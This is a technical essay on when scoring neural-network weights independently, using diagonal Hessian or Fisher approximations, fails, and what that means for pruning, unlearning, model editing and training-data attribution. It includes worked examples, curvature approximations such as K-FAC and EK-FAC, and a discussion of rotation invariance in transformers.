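# Treating network weights as independent: when the approximation fails, and what that means for pruning, unlearning, model editing and data attribution

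## What it means to score each weight separately

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Large language models have billions of weights, and several kinds of work on them depend on knowing what happens to the model if certain weights change. Pruning deletes weights to make a model smaller. Unlearning alters weights to remove some piece of knowledge, and model editing alters them to replace one fact with another. Training-data attribution traces a behaviour back to training examples, often by estimating what the weights would have been if an example had counted for less.

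Nobody can test every combination of changes to billions of weights, so people estimate the effects. The estimates that need the least computation score each weight separately and add up the scores. This assumes that the effect of changing one weight does not depend on the others, which is false in a real network. For example, suppose one weight multiplies a signal and a weight in the next layer multiplies the result. Halving the first weight changes the output a lot if the second is large, and not at all if the second is zero.

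### The second-order expansion

Take a network with weights w and change them by a small amount d. Write g for the gradient, the slope of the loss along each weight, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Entry (i, j) of H is the rate at which changing weight j alters the slope along weight i. The change in the loss is then approximately

g·d + ½ dᵀHd

or, written out weight by weight,

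Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢdᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different weights. That last sum holds the interactions, to second order: the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. The diagonal approximation sets every Hᵢⱼ between different weights to zero. If the network also sits at a minimum of the loss, so that g is zero, all that remains is ½ Σ Hᵢᵢdᵢ².

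Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, made this reduction to decide which weights to delete from a network that read handwritten digits. The network had only about 2,600 weights, but they already considered its Hessian, with some 6.5 million terms, enormous and very difficult to compute. Their "extremal" assumption is that training has converged, which removes g. Their "quadratic" assumption treats terms beyond second order as negligible, and their "diagonal" assumption removes the cross terms. Deleting weight i means setting dᵢ = −wᵢ, so each weight gets the score ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ². The three assumptions can fail separately. Stopping training early breaks the extremal one, and large weight changes can break the quadratic one, so a bad prediction from such a score does not by itself show that interactions between weights caused the error.

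If only one weight changes, there are no cross terms, so the diagonal formula omits nothing. Changing 1,000 weights gives 1,000 diagonal terms and 499,500 cross terms, one for each pair of weights. Most of the cross terms may be tiny, and they may partly cancel, but their number grows with the square of the number of changed weights.

Scoring each weight separately makes it easy to choose which weights to remove. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning whole units (neurons) by replacing them with constants, proves that without cross terms the best set of k units to remove is the k units with the lowest scores, which can be found by sorting. With cross terms, the score of a set is no longer the sum of its members' scores, so the lowest-scoring units may not form the best set.

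### Four matrices that go by the name of curvature

The Hessian's size can be a problem, and so can its curvature. Where the curvature is negative, the quadratic formula predicts an ever larger improvement the further the weights move in that direction. Most tools therefore use a substitute.

The usual substitute for the Hessian H is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which comes from splitting the computation into two steps. The network maps weights to outputs, and the loss function maps outputs to a number. The Hessian then splits as H = G + R. G is the average over examples of JᵀH_outJ, where J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. R collects the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.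 Using G in place of H amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights, and for the usual convex losses G never has negative curvature.

G equals H when the network is linear in its weights, or when the slope of the loss is zero at every output on every example, which means a near-perfect fit. A minimum is not enough, because the weight gradients there only have to cancel on average. In networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones), G and H agree within a layer but can differ between layers. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, wrote that the two coincide for these networks wherever the Hessian exists, but Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give a two-weight counterexample, u = w₂·ReLU(w₁x). The second derivative of u along either weight alone is zero, but the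 mixed derivative equals x whenever the unit is active. Switching to Gauss-Newton can therefore change some interactions between layers even before any diagonal approximation.

The Fisher matrix is an average over inputs. For each input, one draws a label from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and multiplies the gradient by its own transpose. The average of these products is the Fisher matrix. Martens shows that it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for a family of losses that includes squared error and softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. For softmax cross-entropy, this requires counting the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, as part of the loss.

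The empirical Fisher is the same average, but with the labels in the data instead of labels drawn from the model, which can make a large difference. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the two approach each other at a minimum if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity, and they argue that large networks rarely meet those conditions. With squared error, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared residual, so the matrix shrinks to zero as the fit improves, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. In Martens's one-weight example, the loss is ½θ². Its curvature and Fisher are both 1 everywhere, but its empirical Fisher is θ², which is zero at the minimum.

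With cross-entropy loss, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher both shrink as a model grows confident, but at different rates. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. With respect to the logit that sets this probability, the Fisher is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller. An important weight can therefore get a low empirical Fisher score because the model fits the chosen examples well.

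This matters because the empirical version is common in practice. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reports that most work using the Fisher diagonal to measure importance takes labels from the data because this requires less computation. The usual method is to compute the gradient on each of a few hundred or a few thousand examples, square every entry, and sum or average the results across examples. This score ignores interactions between weights and uses labels from the data instead of the model, and only the first approximation is hard to avoid. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

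### From the full matrix down to one number

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical size for a language model, has about 16.8 million weights. Its curvature matrix H has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes per entry, storing H would take 1.1 petabytes, or half that using symmetry, while the weights themselves take up 67 megabytes. Predicting the damage from a given change requires only H, but calculating how the remaining weights should adjust, or how they would have differed with other training data, requires its inverse, H⁻¹. Inverting H in the ordinary way would take on the order of 5 × 10²¹ operations.

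Methods therefore keep only part of the matrix. The table orders the options by how much interaction they keep.

| Approximation | Interactions kept | Numbers stored for the layer | At 4 bytes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full matrix | All, within and between layers | 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and as many again for each pairing with another layer of this size | 1.1 petabytes and up |
| Block-diagonal | All within the layer, none between layers | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 petabytes |
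| K-FAC | Within the layer, in a restricted product form | 33.6 million | 134 megabytes |
| EK-FAC | Within the layer, along K-FAC's directions, with re-estimated curvature | 50.3 million | 201 megabytes |
| Diagonal | None | 16.8 million | 67 megabytes |
| Identity | None, and every weight has the same curvature | None | None |

For a network with 100 layers of equal size, the full matrix has 10,000 blocks, and the block-diagonal approximation keeps only 100 of them. Hong and colleagues explain that a discarded block is large when the weights of its two layers change the outputs in similar ways. Each remaining block is still far too big to store, so the approximation is mostly a step toward a smaller one.

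*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) proposed K-FAC, an approximation that shrinks the block. The weight that connects input j to output i has a gradient equal to the activity aⱼ of that input times the gradient gᵢ arriving at that output. The Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is therefore the average of a product of four numbers, two input activities and two output gradients. K-FAC replaces this average with the average of the activity product times the average of the gradient product. The whole block can then be computed from two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the covariance of the inputs, A, and the covariance of the output gradients, S (strictly, averages of products, without subtracting the means). Its inverse can be computed from the inverses of A and S, which takes roughly 10¹¹ operations instead of 5 × 10²¹.

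K-FAC assumes that products of activities are statistically independent of products of gradients. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions, though they found it fairly accurate in the small network they examined. It would be exact if activities and gradients jointly followed a Gaussian distribution and the gradients averaged zero. It fails when, for example, the same inputs produce both high activity and large error signals, because K-FAC cannot represent that the two occur together.

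EK-FAC corrects part of K-FAC's error. Any curvature matrix has perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, that do not interact with each other, so each has its own separate curvature. K-FAC approximates these directions using the eigenvectors of A and S, but the curvature it assigns to each is a product of one number from A and one from S, which may not match the real value. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep K-FAC's directions but remeasure the curvature along each one by projecting every example's gradient onto it, squaring the results and averaging them. They prove that the total squared error over all entries of the block is never larger than K-FAC's, but note that this does not guarantee a better result after inversion. Because the directions are unchanged, EK-FAC still omits any interactions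 between them.

Language models add a complication because a layer's gradient is a sum over the many tokens (pieces of text) in each sequence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, handles this by fitting A and S as if the tokens were independent and then measuring the curvatures with the full summed gradients. For a square layer, EK-FAC stores three times as many numbers as the layer has weights, and for a layer four times as wide on one side as on the other, it stores 5.25 times as many. For the largest models, the method splits each layer into smaller blocks to save memory.

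Neither K-FAC nor EK-FAC scores each weight separately. EK-FAC keeps one curvature number per direction, and George and colleagues describe it as a diagonal approximation in different coordinates. Each of those coordinates is generally a mixture of all 16.8 million weights in the layer, so the matrix has non-zero entries throughout when it is written in terms of the weights. Both methods ignore interactions between layers and any interactions within a layer that the product form cannot express.

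An approximation that keeps more interactions between weights can still be less accurate on some entries of the curvature matrix. The diagonal approximation gets each weight's own curvature right, up to sampling noise, but K-FAC generally doesn't, because even on the diagonal it replaces the average of aⱼ²gᵢ² with the average of aⱼ² times the average of gᵢ².

The last simplification replaces the Hessian with a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives every weight the same curvature. The score for deleting a weight is then proportional to wᵢ², so ranking weights by score is the same as ranking them by size. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork describe deleting the smallest weights as the second-order method with a Hessian proportional to the identity, and Optimal Brain Damage as the same method with a diagonal Hessian.

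### Which approximation each field uses

Pruning mostly uses the identity or a diagonal matrix. The popular score Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the norm of its input, and *Beyond Size* (2023) derives that form by dropping interactions first between a layer's output neurons and then between its inputs. The safety claim is that the smaller model still behaves like the one people tested. Many unlearning methods select or dampen weights with a diagonal Fisher, usually the empirical one, to support the claim that dangerous knowledge is gone and everything else is intact. Editing methods for language models commonly keep the input covariance of the layer they change, which is one of K-FAC's two factors, and the claim is that the edit did no other damage. Attribution uses a closer approximation, usually EK-FAC, to support claims that particular training documents caused a behaviour. *Better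 Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an optimizer that takes many noisy steps gains little from precise curvature, so the popular optimizer Adam uses only a diagonal, while someone tracing a behaviour to its data will usually accept more computation to get a better inverse. The paper adds that the inverse from EK-FAC is still biased, and that using more compute on EK-FAC alone offers no simple way to remove the bias.

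## How ignored interactions change the answer

Leaving out the cross terms can make the predicted increase in loss too low or too high. Two weights are enough to show both errors. In the examples below, the loss is exactly quadratic and the weights start at a minimum, so any prediction error comes from the diagonal approximation alone.

### Redundant and cancelling weights

The loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The two weights are redundant in that the loss depends only on their sum. Setting either one to zero raises the loss by 0.5, as the diagonal score correctly predicts. Setting both to zero raises it by ½ × 2² = 2, but their scores add up to only 1. The missing 1 is the cross term H₁₂d₁d₂, where H₁₂ = 1 and the weight changes d₁ and d₂ are both −1.

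The error grows with the number of redundant weights. If n weights, each equal to 1, have to add up to n, each one still has a score of 0.5. The scores therefore predict that removing all of them will increase the loss by n/2, but the actual increase is n²/2, n times as much. For 100 weights, the predicted increase is 50 and the actual increase is 5,000.

In the loss ½(w₁ − w₂)², again at w₁ = w₂ = 1, the weights cancel each other. Removing either one alone raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged because the difference is still zero. The sum of their scores predicts an increase of 1.

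The direction of the error depends on the signs of the weights as well as the Hessian. The loss ½(w₁ + w₂)² has the same Hessian as the redundant pair, but it has a minimum at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, where the weights cancel. A large positive Hᵢⱼ therefore doesn't by itself mean two weights are redundant.

These examples are the two extremes. If the curvature is never negative, as with the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices, the quadratic cost of changing k weights lies between zero and k times the sum of their separate costs. Each weight change moves the network's outputs by some vector, and with squared error, the joint cost is half the squared length of the sum of these vectors, averaged over examples. This cost is zero if the vectors cancel completely and reaches the upper limit if they are all equal.

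Very small interactions can add up when many weights change. Suppose k weight changes would each raise the loss by the same amount separately, and each pair adds a cross term that is a fraction ρ of what a fully redundant pair would add. The joint increase is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the sum of the separate increases. With ρ = 0.001, changing 1,000 weights raises the loss by about twice what the diagonal approximation predicts, and changing a million raises it by about 1,000 times the prediction (though the quadratic formula would probably have failed by then). If the cross terms have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the diagonal approximation is about right. Judging the approximation therefore requires knowing whether the cross terms mostly have the same sign, as well as the typical size of the off-diagonal entries.

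Sorting by score can select the wrong weights to delete. Suppose each weight in the redundant pair scores 0.5, and removing a third, unrelated weight raises the loss by 0.6. Deleting the two lowest-scoring weights removes the redundant pair, which raises the loss by 2, although their scores add up to 1. Deleting the third weight and one of the pair would have raised it by 1.1. Redundant weights are the bigger worry for someone claiming that a change did little other damage, because the sum of their scores underestimates the effect of removing them together.

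### Fixed weights and readjusted weights

In all of these examples, the remaining weights stayed fixed. Under that condition, removing weight i raises the quadratic loss by ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². If the other weights can then adjust to minimize the loss, the increase is ½wᵢ²/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. Hassibi and Stork's pruning method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, ranks weights by this second increase.

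Adjusting the remaining weights can greatly reduce the loss increase from removing one. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1 and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.9. Removing the first weight, of size w, raises the loss by 0.5w² if the second stays fixed. If the second weight shifts by 0.9w to compensate, the increase falls by 81%, to ½(1 − 0.9²)w² = 0.095w². The inverse Hessian gives the same result, since its diagonal entries are 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and dividing w² by twice that value gives 0.095w².

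A diagonal approximation cannot represent this difference between the fixed and readjusted costs. The inverse of a diagonal matrix has 1/Hᵢᵢ on its diagonal, so both formulas give 0.5w². In a network with positive curvature, the readjusted cost is never above the fixed cost, because the other weights can always be left unchanged.

If nobody will train the model again, the relevant measure is the damage that deleting weights does while the remaining weights stay fixed. That measure can mislead if someone does train it again. Suppose someone deletes weights to remove a dangerous ability, and the ability gets much worse. Further training may recover most of it through the remaining weights, so the initial drop doesn't show that the ability is hard to restore.

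Training-data attribution always involves readjustment, because it estimates where all the weights would have ended up with different data. The error from a diagonal approximation can be even larger here. With the same matrix, a push of size 1 shifts the weights by 1/1.9, or about 0.53, if it moves both equally in the same direction, and by 1/0.1, or 10, if it moves them equally in opposite directions. The diagonal approximation predicts a shift of 1 in both cases.

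### Independence depends on the coordinates

Those two pushes lie along the directions that don't interact in the curvature matrix. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and v = (w₂ − w₁)/√2. In these coordinates, the matrix has 1.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a diagonal approximation is exact. The rotation doesn't change the loss at any point, so whether two parameters are independent depends partly on the choice of coordinates for the network's weights.

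For most rotations, deleting u or v isn't a realistic operation. Tools act on the weights, setting u to zero would change both weights at once, and no network of the same design has u and v as its weights. But some changes of coordinates produce another ordinary network, with different weights and exactly the same behaviour.

The simplest example is a rescaling. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) describes how multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weight by λ leaves the function it computes unchanged. Suppose a unit with an input of 1, an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2 exactly fits a target of 0.2 under squared error. With λ = 10, the incoming weight becomes 1 and the outgoing weight becomes 0.2, but the output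 is still 0.2.

| | Incoming, before | Incoming, after | Outgoing, before | Outgoing, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fisher entry (here equal to Hᵢᵢ) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Score ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Rescaling reverses the weights' rankings by size and by Fisher entry. The score ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² stays the same, because the curvature falls by a factor of λ² while the squared weight rises by the same factor. The score is also correct, since removing either weight takes the output from 0.2 to zero and raises the loss by ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. So a method that selects weights by their Fisher entries alone, as many unlearning methods do, partly depends on a scale that the network's behaviour does not determine. Gonon and colleagues show that rescaling can make the ordinary distance between two settings of the weights arbitrarily large without changing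 the outputs of either.

Many language models use gated units, which multiply a nonlinear signal by a linear one. Multiplying the linear signal's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Making a diagonal approximation exact requires a rotation. Rescaling is not enough because it doesn't change the relative strength of each interaction, Hᵢⱼ/√(HᵢᵢHⱼⱼ).

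### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. For each token, a vector called the residual stream passes from block to block. Each block multiplies this vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear operation, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream. Between blocks, many models divide the vector by its length, a step called RMSNorm.

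*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that one can rotate this stream in any way without changing what the model computes. An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Multiplying the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, by Q rotates the stream from the start. RMSNorm only divides a vector by its length, so its result is rotated but otherwise unchanged. Multiplying each block's input matrix by the transpose of Q undoes the rotation before the block's nonlinear operation. Multiplying each output matrix by Q then makes the block add a rotated result to the rotated stream. At the end, the matrix that produces the predictions undoes the rotation again.

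The same Q has to apply to every block, because all blocks add to the same stream. A stream of 4,096 numbers still leaves about 8.4 million free angles to choose. The theorem also requires first moving any separate scale factors in RMSNorm into the next weight matrix. *SliceGPT* converts models that use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, to the RMSNorm form first. It does this because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, subtracting the mean treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from all others.

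*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) adds a smaller rotation inside each attention head, between the matrix that produces the head's values and the one that produces its output. This rotation can also be merged into the weights. The same method does not work for queries and keys in models that encode position by modifying these vectors, because the modification comes between the weights and the point where the rotations would cancel.

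Each of these rotations mixes weights, which changes their individual scores. Suppose a unit receives two coordinates of the stream, each with a weight of 1. Let the total squared activity of each coordinate be 1 and the total of their products be 0.9, so that the curvature matrix is the same as before. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores each weight by multiplying its square by the total squared activity of its coordinate, which here gives 1 for each weight and 2 in total. Now rotate the stream by 45 degrees. The weights become 1.41 and 0, and the squared activities become 1.9 and 0.1, so the scores are 3.8 and 0. Deleting both weights causes a squared output error of 3.8 in either version, but the scores add up to that only after the rotation.

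Gu and colleagues say that rotation doesn't change the total importance of a layer's weights. They approximate the sum of the importance scores by the squared size of the layer's output, which rotation does preserve. But the example shows that the sum itself can change when the rotation is applied to correlated inputs.

The paper also shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter in practice. Its method searches for rotations that concentrate the scores on fewer weights without changing the function the model computes, then prunes as usual. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B with Wanda, a pruning score that ignores interactions, raised perplexity (lower means better text prediction) from 6.14 to 9.86. When the model was rotated first, perplexity rose only to 7.82.

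This is good evidence that per-weight scores depend on the coordinates, but it does not measure the error due to ignored interactions. In the same test with SparseGPT, which accounts for interactions between a layer's inputs, rotation helped about as much, lowering perplexity from 9.57 to 7.60. Much of the gain probably comes from having more unimportant weights to delete, not from more accurate scores. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because each layer gets its own rotation and the final model has to store an extra matrix for each one. These matrices add about 0.5 billion numbers in total, or 6.7% of the original model.

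A rotation can also spread importance out. *QuaRot* uses randomized rotations to make models easier to store in 4-bit numbers. In the tenth layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a few coordinates of the stream have far larger values than the rest, and after such a rotation none do. Training evidently favoured certain coordinates, since randomly chosen ones would not have had these outliers. The model's outputs do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but any score based on the size of individual weights or activations does.

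### Are neurons the natural coordinates?

The argument from rotations has a limit because each feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to every hidden unit, or neuron, separately, which ties the computation to particular coordinates. Rotating the inputs, applying the function and rotating back generally gives a different result from applying the function directly. Suppose two ReLU units receive 1 and −1. They output 1 and 0. If the inputs are first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, they become 0 and −1.41, the ReLUs turn both into 0, and rotating back leaves 0 and 0.

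*Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) states that rotating a hidden layer preserves the network's function only if the rotation doesn't affect the activation function. The same limit applies to *QuaRot*, which has to insert an extra operation each time the model runs to rotate the activations of the feed-forward neurons. Its rotation of the residual stream needs no extra operation.

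Several recent studies support treating neurons as natural units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Researchers train these separate networks to re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features, because they had long assumed that neurons were too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was mostly wrong. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations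 and on what counts as one job.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

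All of this evidence concerns neurons, not single weights. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a gated neuron has 8,192 incoming weights and 4,096 outgoing ones. Each weight connects the neuron, whose coordinate is special, to a coordinate of the residual stream, and the stream's coordinates can be rotated. Rotating them can change all 12,288 weights without changing the neuron's activity on any input. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning even if none of its individual weights do. I expect this problem to affect scores for whole neurons less than scores for single weights.

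Neurons with clear meanings also aren't necessarily independent. Two neurons that do the same job can both be easy to interpret, but they are redundant. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This is consistent with redundancy, but they did not compare the effect of changing the neurons together with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

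The number of neurons involved may also grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on a given token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold, so roughly 400 times as many pairs could interact.

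### Errors with other causes

One can test whether interactions caused a bad prediction by measuring them, without estimating curvature. The interaction effect is the change in loss from removing all the weights together, minus the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. If a score is meant to predict the effect of removing a weight while the others stay fixed, and it is wrong even for a single weight, something other than interactions must be causing that error.

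One common cause is the use of the empirical Fisher in place of the Fisher. The empirical Fisher is technically a Gauss-Newton matrix if one treats the probability of the correct label as the network's output and only the negative logarithm as the loss. Some people defend the substitution on this basis, but Kunstner and colleagues argue that it doesn't follow. A Gauss-Newton matrix is only guaranteed to match the Hessian at a near-perfect fit if the slope of the loss with respect to the output is zero there. The slope of a logarithm is never zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

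The empirical Fisher is also defended on the grounds that the two matrices agree near a minimum if the model fits the data well, but high accuracy is no evidence that they do. Kunstner and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on several artificial datasets. The empirical Fisher was a good approximation at the minimum when the data met the classifier's assumptions, although accuracy was only 73%. When the data violated those assumptions, it was badly wrong despite accuracy of 85% or more. They suggest that the empirical Fisher is more useful as a measure of noise in the gradients than of curvature.

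Ignoring interactions may do only modest damage in some applications. Li and colleagues compared the empirical Fisher diagonal with an even rougher substitute, the running average of squared gradients that the optimizer Adam already keeps. Across six settings, the two performed similarly, and both beat methods that used neither. This suggests that some applications tolerate a crude score, but the comparison did not include a matrix with interactions.

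Three other errors are easy to mistake for the effect of ignored interactions:

- The change may be too large for a quadratic formula. In the ReLU example, deleting both weights costs 0.02, the same as deleting one. The diagonal formula predicts 0.04, and the full quadratic formula, with the correct cross term, predicts 0.08. Including the interaction makes the prediction worse here, because the neglected higher-order terms are as large as the quadratic ones.
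- The estimate may be noisy. If a weight matters on only one example in 1,000, a random sample of 300 examples will miss it 74% of the time, and the weight will get a score of zero. Sampling can also create false interactions, so a fuller matrix isn't automatically more accurate when the sample is small.
- The minimum may be flat in some directions. For the redundant pair, any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, so H has no inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small number to each diagonal entry. The true readjusted cost of removing one weight is zero, but the formula gives about 0.1 with a damping of 0.1 and about 0.01 with a damping of 0.01, so the answer mostly reflects the damping. Zero curvature doesn't guarantee a harmless change either: the loss (w − 1)⁴ has no curvature at w = 1, but setting w to zero costs 1.

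## How much curvature lies off the diagonal in real networks

An example with two weights shows what ignoring interactions between weights can do, but not how strong those interactions are in real networks. For a linear layer, the simplest part of a network, the interactions follow directly from the inputs.

### Interactions inside a layer

A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W, and each row of W holds the weights that feed one output. If the loss is half the squared distance between Wx and a target, its slope along the weight from input j to output i is the error in that output times xⱼ. Raising the weight from input k to the same output changes the error in proportion to xₖ, so the curvature entry for the two weights is the average of xⱼxₖ over the data. Weights in other rows don't affect this output, so the curvature entries between weights in different rows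 are zero. The layer's curvature matrix therefore consists of identical blocks along the diagonal, one per row, each equal to E[xxᵀ], the average of x times its own transpose.

A diagonal approximation is exact only if xⱼxₖ averages to zero for every pair of distinct inputs. This average is the covariance of the two inputs plus the product of their means, so, barring a coincidence, the inputs have to be uncorrelated and have means of zero.

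The output of a ReLU is never negative, so a layer that receives its inputs from ReLUs fails the second condition. Suppose each input is an independent standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) passed through a ReLU. It then has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a mean square of 0.5. Every diagonal entry of the block is 0.5, and every off-diagonal entry is 1/(2π), or about 0.159, which is about 0.318 times the diagonal value. Because the inputs are independent, these interactions come entirely from their positive means.

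With 1,000 inputs, about 99% of the block's sum of squared entries lies off the diagonal. If all 1,000 weights in a row move by the same amount, the loss rises about 319 times as much as the diagonal predicts (1 + 999 × 0.318). In the other 999 directions, where the changes add up to zero, the true curvature is 0.68 times the diagonal's value. The diagonal is therefore a tolerable approximation in all but one direction, and the size of its error depends on how closely a tool's changes align with that direction.

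If the layer also adds a constant to each output, a change of coordinates removes the interactions in the example. The change subtracts the mean from each input and adjusts the constants to compensate, which leaves the function the same. Deleting a weight in the new coordinates means replacing its input with the input's mean instead of with zero. Weights on correlated inputs would still interact.

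### Why rows nearly separate

Rows separate exactly under squared loss, but language models use cross-entropy, where the softmax connects all outputs. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated the strength of this connection before training. In a linear classifier with C classes, the Hessian block for class i with itself is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xxᵀ, where pᵢ is the model's probability for class i. The block for classes i and j is the average of −pᵢpⱼxxᵀ. An untrained model gives every class a probability of roughly 1/C, so the second block is smaller by a factor of about C − 1.

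The paper proves this estimate for random Gaussian inputs and random initial weights, as the number of inputs and the number of examples grow together. If a block's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the ratio of the blocks between classes to those within a class falls as 1/C. A second theorem shows that in networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the ratio falls as 1/C in the output layer and as 1/√C in the hidden layer. The reason for the slower rate is easy to see with squared loss, where the block for two hidden neurons is proportional to the dot product of their outgoing weights, and two random vectors become nearly perpendicular as they gain entries.

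Earlier work had attributed this pattern to the cross-entropy loss, because a network with two classes showed it under cross-entropy but not under squared loss. Dong and colleagues found it under both losses in a network that sorts images into 100 classes. They present a large number of classes as one sufficient cause, and note that language models have tens of thousands of classes or more, one for each token.

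The theorems don't cover trained networks or blocks that pair one layer with another. Their results for hidden neurons may also carry over poorly to trained networks, where outgoing weights aren't random. Ignoring interactions is most dangerous for redundant neurons, because when two neurons are active on the same inputs and have the same outgoing weights, the block that connects them is as large as either neuron's own block, however many classes there are.

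Small off-diagonal blocks can also add up. Adding the same vector to every row of a softmax classifier changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same, and the curvature in that direction is zero. In each row of blocks, the C − 1 small negative blocks off the diagonal exactly cancel the large positive one on it. An approximation that keeps only the diagonal blocks would wrongly predict an increase in loss.

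The authors followed small networks through training, and the row blocks remained visible to the end. In the thesis *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, Zhang (2026), one of these authors, extends the observations to a four-layer network. At the start, blocks that pair distant layers were full of sizeable entries, which faded during training. The thesis also plots the curvature of a transformer's separate modules. Most of them show one block per row, while the query and key matrices show one block per attention head.

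### A block-diagonal matrix is not a diagonal one

This evidence supports treating different rows as roughly independent, but not the weights within a row. In the earlier layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each row has 4,096 weights and about 8.4 million pairs of weights. If there were no curvature between rows, only one in 4,096 of the remaining entries of the curvature matrix would be on the diagonal. For a query matrix whose heads have 128 outputs each, the block for a single head covers over 500,000 weights.

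The theorems are uninformative here because they assume independent inputs with zero mean, an assumption that removes the main source of interactions within a row.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), an unlearning paper, goes from a block approximation of curvature to a diagonal one. Its method, MANSU, selects the feed-forward layers that matter most for some dangerous knowledge and trains only those to forget it. To protect other abilities, it prevents updates to any weight whose diagonal Fisher entry is in the top 1%. The paper presents this mask as an approximation to the ideal version, which would restrict the update to directions in which the loss on other material has no curvature.

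An appendix bounds the resulting error in the update by the length of the gradient times ‖E‖/τ, where E is the off-diagonal part of the curvature matrix of the chosen layers, ‖E‖ is its largest curvature in absolute value, and τ is the cutoff for blocking a weight. The appendix argues that ‖E‖/τ is far below 1 because the Fisher matrix of Llama-3.1-8B is approximately block-diagonal by layer, citing Martens.

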